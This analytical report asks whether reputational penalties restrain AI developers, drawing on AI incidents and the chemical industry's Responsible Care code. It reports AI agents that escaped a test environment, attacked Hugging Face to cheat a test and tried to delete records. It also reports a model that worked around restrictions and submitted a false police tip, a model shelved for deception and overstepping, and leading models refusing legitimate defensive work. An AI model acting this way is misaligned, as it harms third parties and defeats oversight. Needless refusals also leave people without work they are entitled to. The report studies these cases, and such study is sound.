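On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with nearly everything they wrote. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas, and that users, AI experts and former executives had criticised it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI published two explanations within a week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to change its training methods and add more guardrails. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it acknowledged risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to users' mental health. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, thought the first statement rather thin and found it more notable that OpenAI had published one at all. Several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

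Conditions for reputational pressure were close to ideal here. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, who could all see the change, knew which company had made it, and were themselves the people at risk. OpenAI could easily fix the problem by restoring the previous version. It apparently suffered no lasting loss, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October.

Customers do not always push for safety, though. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 with GPT-5, which was less prone to flattery, so many people complained that the company restored the old model for paying users within days.

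### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI's chatbot Grok can post its answers publicly on X, the social network that Elon Musk also controls. In early July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said on 9 July that it had been "too compliant to user prompts", as PolitiFact reported. xAI removed posts, apologised, and said it had deleted the code responsible.

Governments reacted within days. afaqs! reported that a Turkish court blocked access to Grok over insults to President Erdoğan and others. Poland complained to the European Commission, and its digital minister said the government would consider a ban, according to The Algemeiner's *Twitter AI’s Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* (2025). X's chief executive resigned the day after the first posts, but there is no evidence that the posts were the reason.

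The posts may also have lost xAI a deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for American federal agencies. The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract* summarises a Wired report that the GSA had been close to a partnership and then backed out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all got agreements. According to heise online's *Grok's anti-Semitic tirades cost xAI government contract*, the insiders who spoke to Wired only suspected that the posts were the cause. FedScoop found that a reseller had dropped xAI from the federal offerings on its website.

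If this was a penalty, it was short. In late September 2025 the GSA announced an agreement with xAI after all, at 42 cents per agency, so the delay cost xAI almost no direct revenue. The Defense Department did not pause its dealings with the company. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that xAI announced a contract with the department worth up to $200 million on 14 July, less than a week after the posts. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the contract in September.

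Grok kept gaining users, and its American market share rose from 1.9% in January 2025 to 14% in December, according to Apptopia. It might have grown even faster without the scandal.

### Grok's sexualised images

Around the end of 2025, X users discovered that Grok would alter photographs of real people to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026) cites researchers' estimate of about 3 million sexualised images. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number involving children at 23,000 or more.

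Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day, as DW reported. Both restored access within about a month. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California announced one two days later. By 15 January, about three weeks after the trend began, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making sexualised images of people, but the fix was partial. Reuters found in February that the separate Grok chatbot still made these images even when a user warned it that the people pictured had not consented. In April NBC News found that Grok was still generating sexualised images publicly.

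The scandal seems to have attracted users at first. Grok's downloads surged as the news broke, according to Kantrowitz (2026), and Apptopia's estimate of its American market share rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. An xAI executive told staff in February that the company's tools had generated 6 billion images in 30 days, six times a figure Google had published for its own tool. An analyst quoted by Reuters attributed Grok's growth mainly to promotion on X, but some of the new users probably came for the images that caused the outrage. When the people harmed are not customers and some customers want the harmful output, a failure can bring in business, and L starts out negative.

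Usage did fall later. According to data from AppMagic, another research firm, cited by Social Media Today, downloads of the app fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reports Similarweb's estimate that daily users of the mobile app fell from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April. Grok, the second most used chatbot app in January, was now fifth, behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

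Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* is more positive, reporting that Grok's American downloads rose 29% in the first quarter of 2026 and its worldwide daily use rose 56%. These figures can all be right, because the January spike could lift the quarter above the previous one even if use was falling by the end. Apptopia also found that Grok lost an unusually large share of its users.

It is unclear whether disgust drove any users away. X had restricted some of Grok's image tools to paying users, and Social Media Today infers that this reduced the audience. If so, xAI lost those users by partly fixing the problem, which would give a company a reason not to fix such a problem.

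Investors seem to have been relaxed. Musk's space company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February at a valuation of $250 billion. SpaceX later warned in its prospectus that investigations could lead to it losing access to some markets, although American law requires companies to list such risks even if they don't expect them to happen. It also set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). Only part of that was for Grok, and $500 million is 0.2% of xAI's valuation.

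The largest penalties may be yet to come. Vergnolle writes that the European Commission's investigation had produced no outcome by 3 December 2026, almost a year after the images spread. She also cites internal documents in which xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

### Lawsuits over young users' suicides

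In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. Character.AI announced new safety features when the suit became public, but it took 13 months to bar under-18s from open-ended conversations. Its reasons for the ban included questions from regulators and recent news reports. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families in January 2026.

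The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks later. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November.

These cases mix reputational pressure with legal liability, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. They show that a family's tragedy can become publicly known as a product's failure when the family has the chat logs, which record the conversation and the product's name.

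Meta, Snap and xAI were not defendants in either lawsuit, but they were affected too. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection agency, ordered them and four other companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's runaway agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that some models also tried to delete or alter records of their actions.

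OpenAI's agents escaped between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that they were its own, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to Reuters' sources, cited in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until Hugging Face published its account.

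Hugging Face, a technical company, detected the intrusion with its own AI tools, but a hospital or a small shop might have missed it. OpenAI later found that the agents had breached four other services.

*The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips to investigate the incident. Experts valued that computing at $4 million to $15 million, but OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget instead of buying more. The delay to research probably cost more. By its own account, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August.

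OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expected its handling of the hack to affect the price. Many people praised the company's candour. Business customers seem to have stayed, since OpenAI's share of API spending was higher in Menlo's September survey than a year earlier. ChatGPT's share of web traffic was falling, but the decline began well before the hack.

The hack also led Anthropic to check its own records, where it found three unrelated cases of models getting into real systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said the test environment had been connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, and OpenAI continued to get most of the attention. That resembles the pattern in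 car recalls, where the first company in a cluster suffers most, though OpenAI's incident was also much worse.

The attack slightly benefited Zhipu, a Chinese rival. According to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*, Hugging Face used Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because leading American models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and refused to help. In the same week, Britain's AI Security Institute said that a model it was investigating had tried to hack the institute's testing systems. The institute did not name the model's developer, so the incident did not harm that developer's reputation.

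On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police's system marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It is too early to see any effect on Anthropic's sales, and Menlo's survey, in which it led the market, predates the announcement.

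Outsiders learned about Anthropic's cases mainly from Anthropic. The police force, for example, would probably never have connected a junk message to an AI developer. If the public punishes disclosure, a company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches.

### Failures at DeepSeek and GenNomis

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's US App Store chart days earlier. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations, and DeepSeek promptly secured it. Italy blocked the app over broader privacy concerns, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about ten weeks.

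That September, an American government centre for AI standards reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards. The American models in the test complied with 8%.

Neither episode appears to have done lasting damage. By April 2026, DeepSeek had more daily app users than Grok, and in Menlo's survey it ranked second to Kimi among open-weight models. Blocking DeepSeek's app doesn't stop other companies from running its model. DeepSeek earns nothing from those companies, so it would lose no revenue if they stopped.

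DeepSeek's failures made the news because it is famous. GenNomis, an image generator from a small South Korean company, was practically unknown until March 2025, when Wired reported that a security researcher had happened to find its database unprotected. The database held tens of thousands of images, including sexual images that appeared to show children. The company's websites went offline after Wired contacted it. In proportion to its size, that was a heavier penalty than any of the famous companies suffered. But a company like that has only a website to lose, and its owners can start another under a new name.

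### Models that companies held back

Reputational pressure should also prevent some failures by leading companies to delay or change their models. OpenAI delayed or changed models repeatedly in 2026. In August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, in September.

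Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

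Jain did not mention reputation, and she may have meant what she said. But OpenAI had good reason to fear another failure. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that a week earlier the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without permission. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day. The Wall Street Journal reported the news before OpenAI confirmed it, which is weak evidence that the company did not shelve the model to win praise.

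Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also cost OpenAI less than it might seem. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. Customers therefore had something new to buy while OpenAI worked on a replacement.

The race effect evidently did not outweigh every other motive. OpenAI paused some of its work in August even though its closest rival, Anthropic, had not slowed down and had just insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

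Moonshot's restraint is more surprising, because open-weight developers usually have less to lose. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, with the stated aim of limiting misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, so Moonshot gave up some ability that legitimate security workers would have wanted. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model is still far better at hacking.

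Moonshot had to act before release, because a developer cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. It is also well known, since its Kimi models lead the open-weight market among American businesses. Anyone who hears that "Kimi" helped a hacker can easily find out who made it. A small developer that quietly removed the same material would probably get no coverage, so public examples of restraint come mostly from well-known companies, whether or not the others are careless.

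### Did penalties shrink as the field grew?

The table compares eight of the incidents.

| Incident | Maker's response | Main known cost | Its business afterwards | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's declaration of love, 2023 | Limited chats within a day | None measured | Record daily users within a month | None visible |
| Gemini's pictures, 2024 | Switched off pictures of people within days | Shares fell over 4%; feature off for six months | Market share grew in 2025 | None visible |
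| DeepSeek's open database, 2025 | Closed it promptly | Hard to separate from wider privacy bans | Ahead of Grok in daily app users by April 2026 | None visible |
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | Began withdrawing the update after three days | Withdrawn update | 500 million weekly users became 800 million in six months | None visible |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | Deleted posts within about a day | Possibly a federal deal, for under two months | Market share kept growing | Three rivals got federal deals first |
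| Grok's sexualised images, 2026 | Partial curbs after about three weeks | Two temporary national blocks; part of a $500 million reserve | Use rose, then fell | New EU ban covers all such tools |
| Suicide lawsuit against Character.AI, 2024 | Some features at once; barred minors from open-ended chat after 13 months | Settlement of unknown size | No reliable figures | Federal inquiry covered seven companies |
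| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Paused some training | $4–15 million of computing; delayed research | Share of business API spending up on the year | Anthropic found cases of its own |

The consequences for makers have not clearly shrunk as the number of providers has grown. The most easily measured loss, the fall in Alphabet's share price, came early, when only a handful of companies offered such chatbots. Grok's makers suffered little for much worse failures when there were more providers. However, OpenAI made the most drastic changes in 2026, when the number of providers was at its highest, by pausing training and then cancelling a finished model.

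Companies in the same market also responded very differently. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within three days, while xAI left image tools partly open for months. The number of providers cannot explain most of this difference, because both companies faced much the same rivals. Who was at risk and who ran the company probably mattered more. Musk controls both xAI and the social network that promotes Grok, so he can ignore critics whom another chief executive would have to satisfy.

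The incidents affected rivals largely through governments. Regulators extended their inquiries and rules to companies that had done nothing wrong in the original incident, but there is little sign that customers abandoned AI as a whole.

Surveys show a similar pattern. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then barely changed, reaching 50% in 2025. The rise came when few companies offered chatbots, and concern did not visibly grow as many more entered the market. The public relations firm Edelman found that trust in AI companies fell from 61% to 53% worldwide in the five years to 2024, and from 50% to 35% in the United States. Yet chatbot use grew enormously over the same period. Regular surveys of trust in individual AI developers seem to be scarce, so it is hard to tell whether Grok's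 scandals hurt only xAI or the whole industry.

Eight incidents are far too few to isolate the effect of crowding, especially when they range from an embarrassing conversation to the deaths of children. Suppose crowding had halved the typical penalty, and penalties otherwise were often nearly three times higher or lower than average (a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms). To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 33 incidents from the small market and 33 from the large one.

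Data on more incidents would not fully isolate the effect of the number of providers, because much else changed between 2023 and 2026. Models became agents that can attack other companies, regulators gained powers and experience, and OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The planned share sales may have raised L for both companies as the number of providers grew, which could hide a fall in the pressure on other providers.

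How much a company loses from an incident also depends on how well it responds. OpenAI lost little from the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, perhaps because customers didn't care much or because it withdrew the update before they could leave. A company that fears a large penalty acts quickly and so loses little, which means that counting only losses understates the pressure it was under.

A fairer comparison would look at the same failure across developers. Researchers could publish the results of one safety test on fifty developers' models on the same day, then track which developers fixed the problem and which lost customers. The sample would at least include obscure developers, who are almost never represented in evidence from scandals.

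## Chemicals: the record of Responsible Care

Researchers can compare American chemical firms that adopted an industry code with firms that did not, over many years. AI still lacks a record like this. An industry code is a set of rules that go further than the law and that firms adopt through an association. The chemical industry includes well over a thousand firms, and many of the biggest have followed a code since 1989. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected figures on toxic emissions from the industry's plants since 1987.

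The Responsible Care code grew out of the disaster in Bhopal, India. On 3 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a plant there belonging to the American company Union Carbide and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes how the disaster also hurt companies that had nothing to do with the leak. Insurers became wary of anything connected with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. A vice-president of Dow Chemical said that a company could have the best record in the world and still suffer when another had an accident.

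*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of people with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while the share with an unfavourable view rose from 40% to 58%. The industry's own polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. People who lived within a few miles of a plant did, presumably because they knew which company owned it.

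In 2002 King, Lenox and Michael Barnett called a reputation shared in this way a "reputation commons", by analogy with a pasture or fishery that many people use and nobody owns. Barnett and King add that some penalties fall on every firm because nobody can tell which was at fault. For example, when the American government could not establish which firms had filled old toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up.

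### What the code asked of firms

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership in October 1989. In the late 1990s the association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output. They accepted ten principles and six sets of rules containing over 100 management practices, on subjects from emergency planning to how customers handle the chemicals.

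The rules specified what firms had to do but not what they had to achieve. The pollution rules required "ongoing" reductions in waste without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association could in theory expel a firm that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so, and one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law often limits how far rivals may punish each other.

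According to Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, this changed slowly. At first only a consultant knew how each member was doing. In 1996 the association began telling a committee of its board which firms were lagging, and board members and staff urged those firms to do more. Some firms reportedly resigned from the association under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code, but to show the ranking only to members. Firms could also invite a team of industry managers and outsiders to review them, and about half had done so by July 2000. Each firm owned its report and chose who saw it, so customers and neighbours still had no reliable way to tell which members were careful.

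### Who joined, and whether they polluted less

King and Lenox used the EPA's figures for 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and branch of the industry.

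In 1990, firms were more likely to be members if they were large, concentrated on chemicals, or had names or brands that business students recognised. Such firms have a lot to lose if the public turns against the industry. But members also polluted more than other firms in the same branch, and they tended to work in dirtier branches. A dirty firm has its own reason to join. After an accident, it can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice, which King and Lenox compare to having insurance.

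Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year between 1990 and 1996. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but most of the acceleration was among non-members. After 1990 the average non-member's annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the average member.

King and Lenox warn against concluding that the code made members worse. When they controlled for permanent differences between firms (fixed effects), the gap was no longer statistically significant. The estimated gap grew to 0.07 standard deviations, but the margin of error grew too. This method measures the code's effect using only firms that joined or left during those six years. Most members had belonged from the start, so the result is weak evidence about them. The safer conclusion is that members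 improved no faster than non-members.

Another way to account for dirtier firms joining is to use factors that made a firm more likely to join but had no direct effect on a particular plant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, which might make joining worthwhile for the whole company but would not by itself change anything at a Dow plant in Louisiana. They also used whether a firm had belonged to the association before the code existed.

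In this working version, which covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants emitted about 5% more toxic air pollution per employee than comparable plants, with a margin of error from 2% less to 12% more. In the 2013 journal version, which covers 3,278 plants, members' toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9% higher than that of comparable plants, and their pollution relative to plant size was 15.1% higher. Plants in general were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the code would have set its members back about four years.

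The estimate triples between versions, so it is not very precise, but neither version suggests that the code reduced pollution overall. The working version found a significant reduction at only about 1% of members' plants. The code worked best at the plants that had polluted most, perhaps because they still had cheap improvements to copy from other members.

### How far one firm's accident hurt the others

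Barnett and King asked whether the code had at least protected the industry's reputation. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations moved from their expected level over the next five days. A fall counts as a spillover, meaning that one firm's failure harmed other firms.

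Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the share prices of other firms in the same branch by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of the code, it cut them by about 1.1%. After the code began, the effect was negligible. Over the whole period, the share price of the firm that had the accident fell by about 1.4%, plus another 2.6% if an employee died.

In the late 1980s, then, each rival lost nearly as much as the firm at fault typically did. Suppose a branch has eleven firms worth $1 billion each. If an accident costs the firm at fault $14 million and the other ten $11 million each, the firm at fault bears 11% of the total loss. With 51 firms, it would bear 2.5% if each rival still lost 1.1% of its value. But each rival's loss might shrink as the number of firms grew, in which case the share borne by the firm at fault would fall less. Barnett and King did not compare industries of different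 sizes, so their data cannot show whether this happens.

The evidence is thinner than the analysis's 30,751 observations suggest, because these are many firms' reactions to the same 92 accidents. Only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal, probably from around four accidents, so unrelated news about the industry in one of those weeks could have moved the 0.3% figure a lot. Barnett and King tested whether spillovers shrank because memories of Bhopal faded, and found no significant evidence that they did. But with one disaster and one code, nobody can rule out that something else changed around 1990.

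The code also unexpectedly protected other firms' share prices when a member of the association had an accident. Before the code, such an accident hurt those prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Under the code, it hurt them by about 0.3 points less. But members were no better protected than non-members from the effects of other firms' accidents, so the whole industry benefited from a code that members paid for.

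Barnett and King think better communication explains this. Members gave thousands of plant tours, told neighbours about risks in advance and helped each other respond after accidents. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he had lost his fears, although he still expected some accidents. Barnett and King did not measure how much firms communicated, so their explanation is plausible but untested. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized members that supports it. Some of these firms said the code had changed little, while others said it had changed their whole way of thinking. Nearly all had become more involved with their local communities, and many interviewees thought this was the code's whole purpose.

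### Did members have fewer accidents?

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same economists as the pollution study, followed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that the code prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 members' plants a year, a 69% reduction. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the code lowered the estimate to 0.66. Even the lower estimate implies savings of about $180 million a year.

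The study in their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had more of these, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants, but the comparison is not fair because members' plants differed in size and in how dangerous their work was. The larger estimate comes from a model that tries to correct for such differences and for firms' decisions to join. The table shows what this estimate implies for members' plants.

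| Type of accident | Rate per 100 plants a year with the code | Estimated rate without the code | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.32 | 4.31 | 2.99 |
| Those involving leaks, fires, explosions or breaches of related safety rules | 0.95 | 6.70 | 5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.60 (not significant) |

These numbers cannot all be right. Without the code, the model's estimate is 6.70 for the leaks, fires and other accidents in the middle row but only 4.31 for all serious accidents, which include them. The reductions in the top two rows are also significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%.

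The smaller estimate is easier to believe. It implies that the code reduced accidents at members' plants by nearly 30%, to 1.59 per 100 plants from the roughly 2.25 they would have had without it. But matching cannot correct for differences that are missing from the data. The code probably prevented some accidents, but the evidence for this is weaker than the 69% suggests.

### Compulsory audits

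King and Lenox had argued that a code needs penalties for violations, and informed outsiders to impose them. The association took a step in that direction in 2005 by requiring member firms to undergo audits by independent organisations.

Two studies detected no effect from the audits. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other plants before and after the change. It covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) applied the same approach to 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

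The most likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a firm had a management system for setting and reviewing its goals, but did not hold it to any particular level of emissions. An earlier conference paper, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, describes this approach. Much of what the auditors checked was also already compulsory, because laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the code by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

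The accident study could also have missed a moderate improvement, because serious accidents happened at one or two plants in a hundred each year in the 1990s. But if audits had greatly improved conduct, at least one of the two studies should probably have detected it. An audit that only confirms that an AI developer has a written safety policy might do equally little to improve conduct.

### The industry's own figures

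The American Chemistry Council presents a much better record. It reports that in 2024 its members' employee safety record was more than four times better than the average for American manufacturing and almost three times better than for the chemical industry overall. Between 2017 and 2024, members reduced the most serious category of accidental releases by 22%. Members report much of the data themselves, and the council says it does not independently verify them.

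These figures do not refute the studies. Large firms with their own safety departments may have fewer everyday injuries whether or not they follow a code. A fall since 2017 would be evidence for the code only if non-members had improved less. Companies also defended the code when researchers first criticised it. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokeswoman for Georgia-Pacific, a member company, said the company believed in the code's goals, but she could not give specifics about its compliance.

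### Explosions get noticed and emissions do not

If the 1990s estimates are roughly right, the code reduced accidents but not pollution. Reputational pressure could explain this if it works mainly on failures that people can see and trace to a company. An explosion happens at a known time, at a plant whose owner is known. Toxic emissions do their damage slowly, and people who fall ill can rarely prove which plant was responsible. Among AI failures, a deleted database is likewise easier to notice and trace than the harm from slightly bad advice.

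Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give cost as another explanation. Accidents lead to compensation claims and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many accidents by focusing more on safety. Cutting pollution usually takes new equipment and may not be profitable where the emissions are legal. On this account, firms would have had the same priorities even if nobody outside the plant had cared about either problem.

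The available data cannot separate these explanations. If visibility were decisive, the code should have reduced fatal accidents the most, since they are the hardest to overlook. Fatal accidents fell by an estimated 55%, less than serious accidents generally, but that estimate rests on only about a hundred fatal accidents. Pollution was not secret, since the EPA's figures let researchers compare plants, but there was no event to draw people's attention to it.

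### A shield for the industry's name

A less flattering explanation is that the code mainly protected the industry's reputation. Spillovers disappeared after 1989 even though members were not cutting their pollution faster than other firms. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish lose their catch whatever people think of them, while pollution hurts a chemical firm mostly by damaging its reputation. The industry's association can therefore help its members by improving their reputation without reducing their pollution.

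This would also weaken the incentive to improve. In the example with eleven firms, an accident costs the ten blameless firms $110 million between them, so they have good reason to push the eleventh to be careful. If a code removes the spillover, they lose that reason. Membership can also make firms look alike, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Outsiders then find it harder to pick out the worst firms, so those firms face less pressure.

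The spillovers may have shrunk because members had become safer, so investors saw an accident at one of them as bad luck rather than a warning about the rest. But in that case investors should have had more confidence in members than in non-members after an accident elsewhere, and Barnett and King found no such difference. That favours the idea that the code acted as a shield. Since accidents also fell, the code probably made plants somewhat safer too, but it seems to have improved the industry's reputation more than its conduct.

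### Why firms stay when outsiders benefit too

If non-members get the same protection, every member is tempted to leave and free-ride. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data on chemical firms to compare two possible reasons for staying: to get a benefit that outsiders do not, or to preserve an arrangement that helps the whole industry. The data fitted the second reason.

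That is partly self-interested. Lenox noted in an earlier working paper, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. A firm with a large enough share of the industry may therefore support a code even if others contribute nothing. In King and Lenox's data, fewer than one in ten firms were members, but they owned about a third of the plants.

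But supporting a code is much easier than following it. For most of the 1990s, a member could pay its dues, send in its self-assessment and operate as before. A low resignation rate is therefore poor evidence that a code works.

### What the record can say about the number of firms

These studies compared members with non-members in one industry. None of them varied the number of firms, so they cannot show whether a code with 20 members would have worked better than one with 180.

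The closest any of these studies comes to testing whether crowding undermines codes is a control variable in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working version, which measures how concentrated each branch of the industry was. On average, members' plants were in branches as concentrated as one with about 14 equal-sized firms, compared with about 16 for other plants. A fairly large rise in concentration was associated with about 3% less pollution per employee, but the margin of error was more than twice as large as the effect. This comparison also covers all plants, whether or not they followed the code. A direct test would examine whether Responsible Care worked better in concentrated branches than in crowded ones.

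There is better evidence that an industry is more likely to have a code when a few firms dominate it. Nash found that only about seven of the thousands of US national trade associations had environmental codes. The chemical, oil and forestry industries, which had some of the best-known codes, were each dominated by a few very large companies. These companies get most of the blame when the industry's reputation suffers, and they can afford to set up a code. The leading AI developers are in a similar position as long as they keep most of the customers.

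Adding members could also weaken an existing code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that new members who free-ride would give the others less reason to improve, though they did not measure this. Membership in King and Lenox's data grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and the firms that joined later were much like the existing members. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's institute, which had fewer members and apparently did better. But a government regulator backed the institute, so its small size may not have been the reason.

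Chemical distributors were stricter than the manufacturers. Their association adopted its own code in 1991 and later made outside checks compulsory. Nash reports that it expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside reviewer, and nine more for refusing inspections of their premises. It did not publish their names. Distributors had a practical reason to accept these rules, because Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the firms that handled their chemicals. A distributor could therefore face a separate inspection from every manufacturer that supplied it, and a manufacturer that was not satisfied could switch to another distributor.

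## Food: shared names, scandals and audited codes

Wine offers a more direct test of the effect of group size than chemicals do. Italy has 407 protected wine names, such as Barolo and Chianti. Any producer in a name's area who follows its rules can use it, and some names have far more producers than others. Researchers can therefore compare the reputations of small and large groups within one industry.

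### Wine names with many producers

Castriota and Delmastro (2015), in *The Economics of Collective Reputation*, compared Italian wine names in 2008 and followed their reputations from 1978 to 2008. They found a nonlinear relationship between a group's size and its reputation, and concluded that admitting every producer who wants to join may be a mistake, because members of large groups free-ride. A student's summary on a course blog, *The Economics of Collective Reputation* (2016), reports that reputation rose with group size up to a peak, after which free-riding set in. It also reports that the study measured reputation by the stars, from one to four, in the British critic Hugh Johnson's wine guide, which covered 723 of the 1,424 Italian wines in the data.

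This is roughly what Fishman and colleagues' model of joint brands predicts, but other explanations fit too. A good name attracts growers, so reputation may affect a group's size as well as depend on it. Castriota and Delmastro tried to avoid this problem by using each group's size from two years earlier, but wine reputations change so slowly that the lag probably makes little difference. The biggest regions may also have land that suits cheap wine. And the stars record a critic's opinion, which is not a direct measure of how much care growers take.

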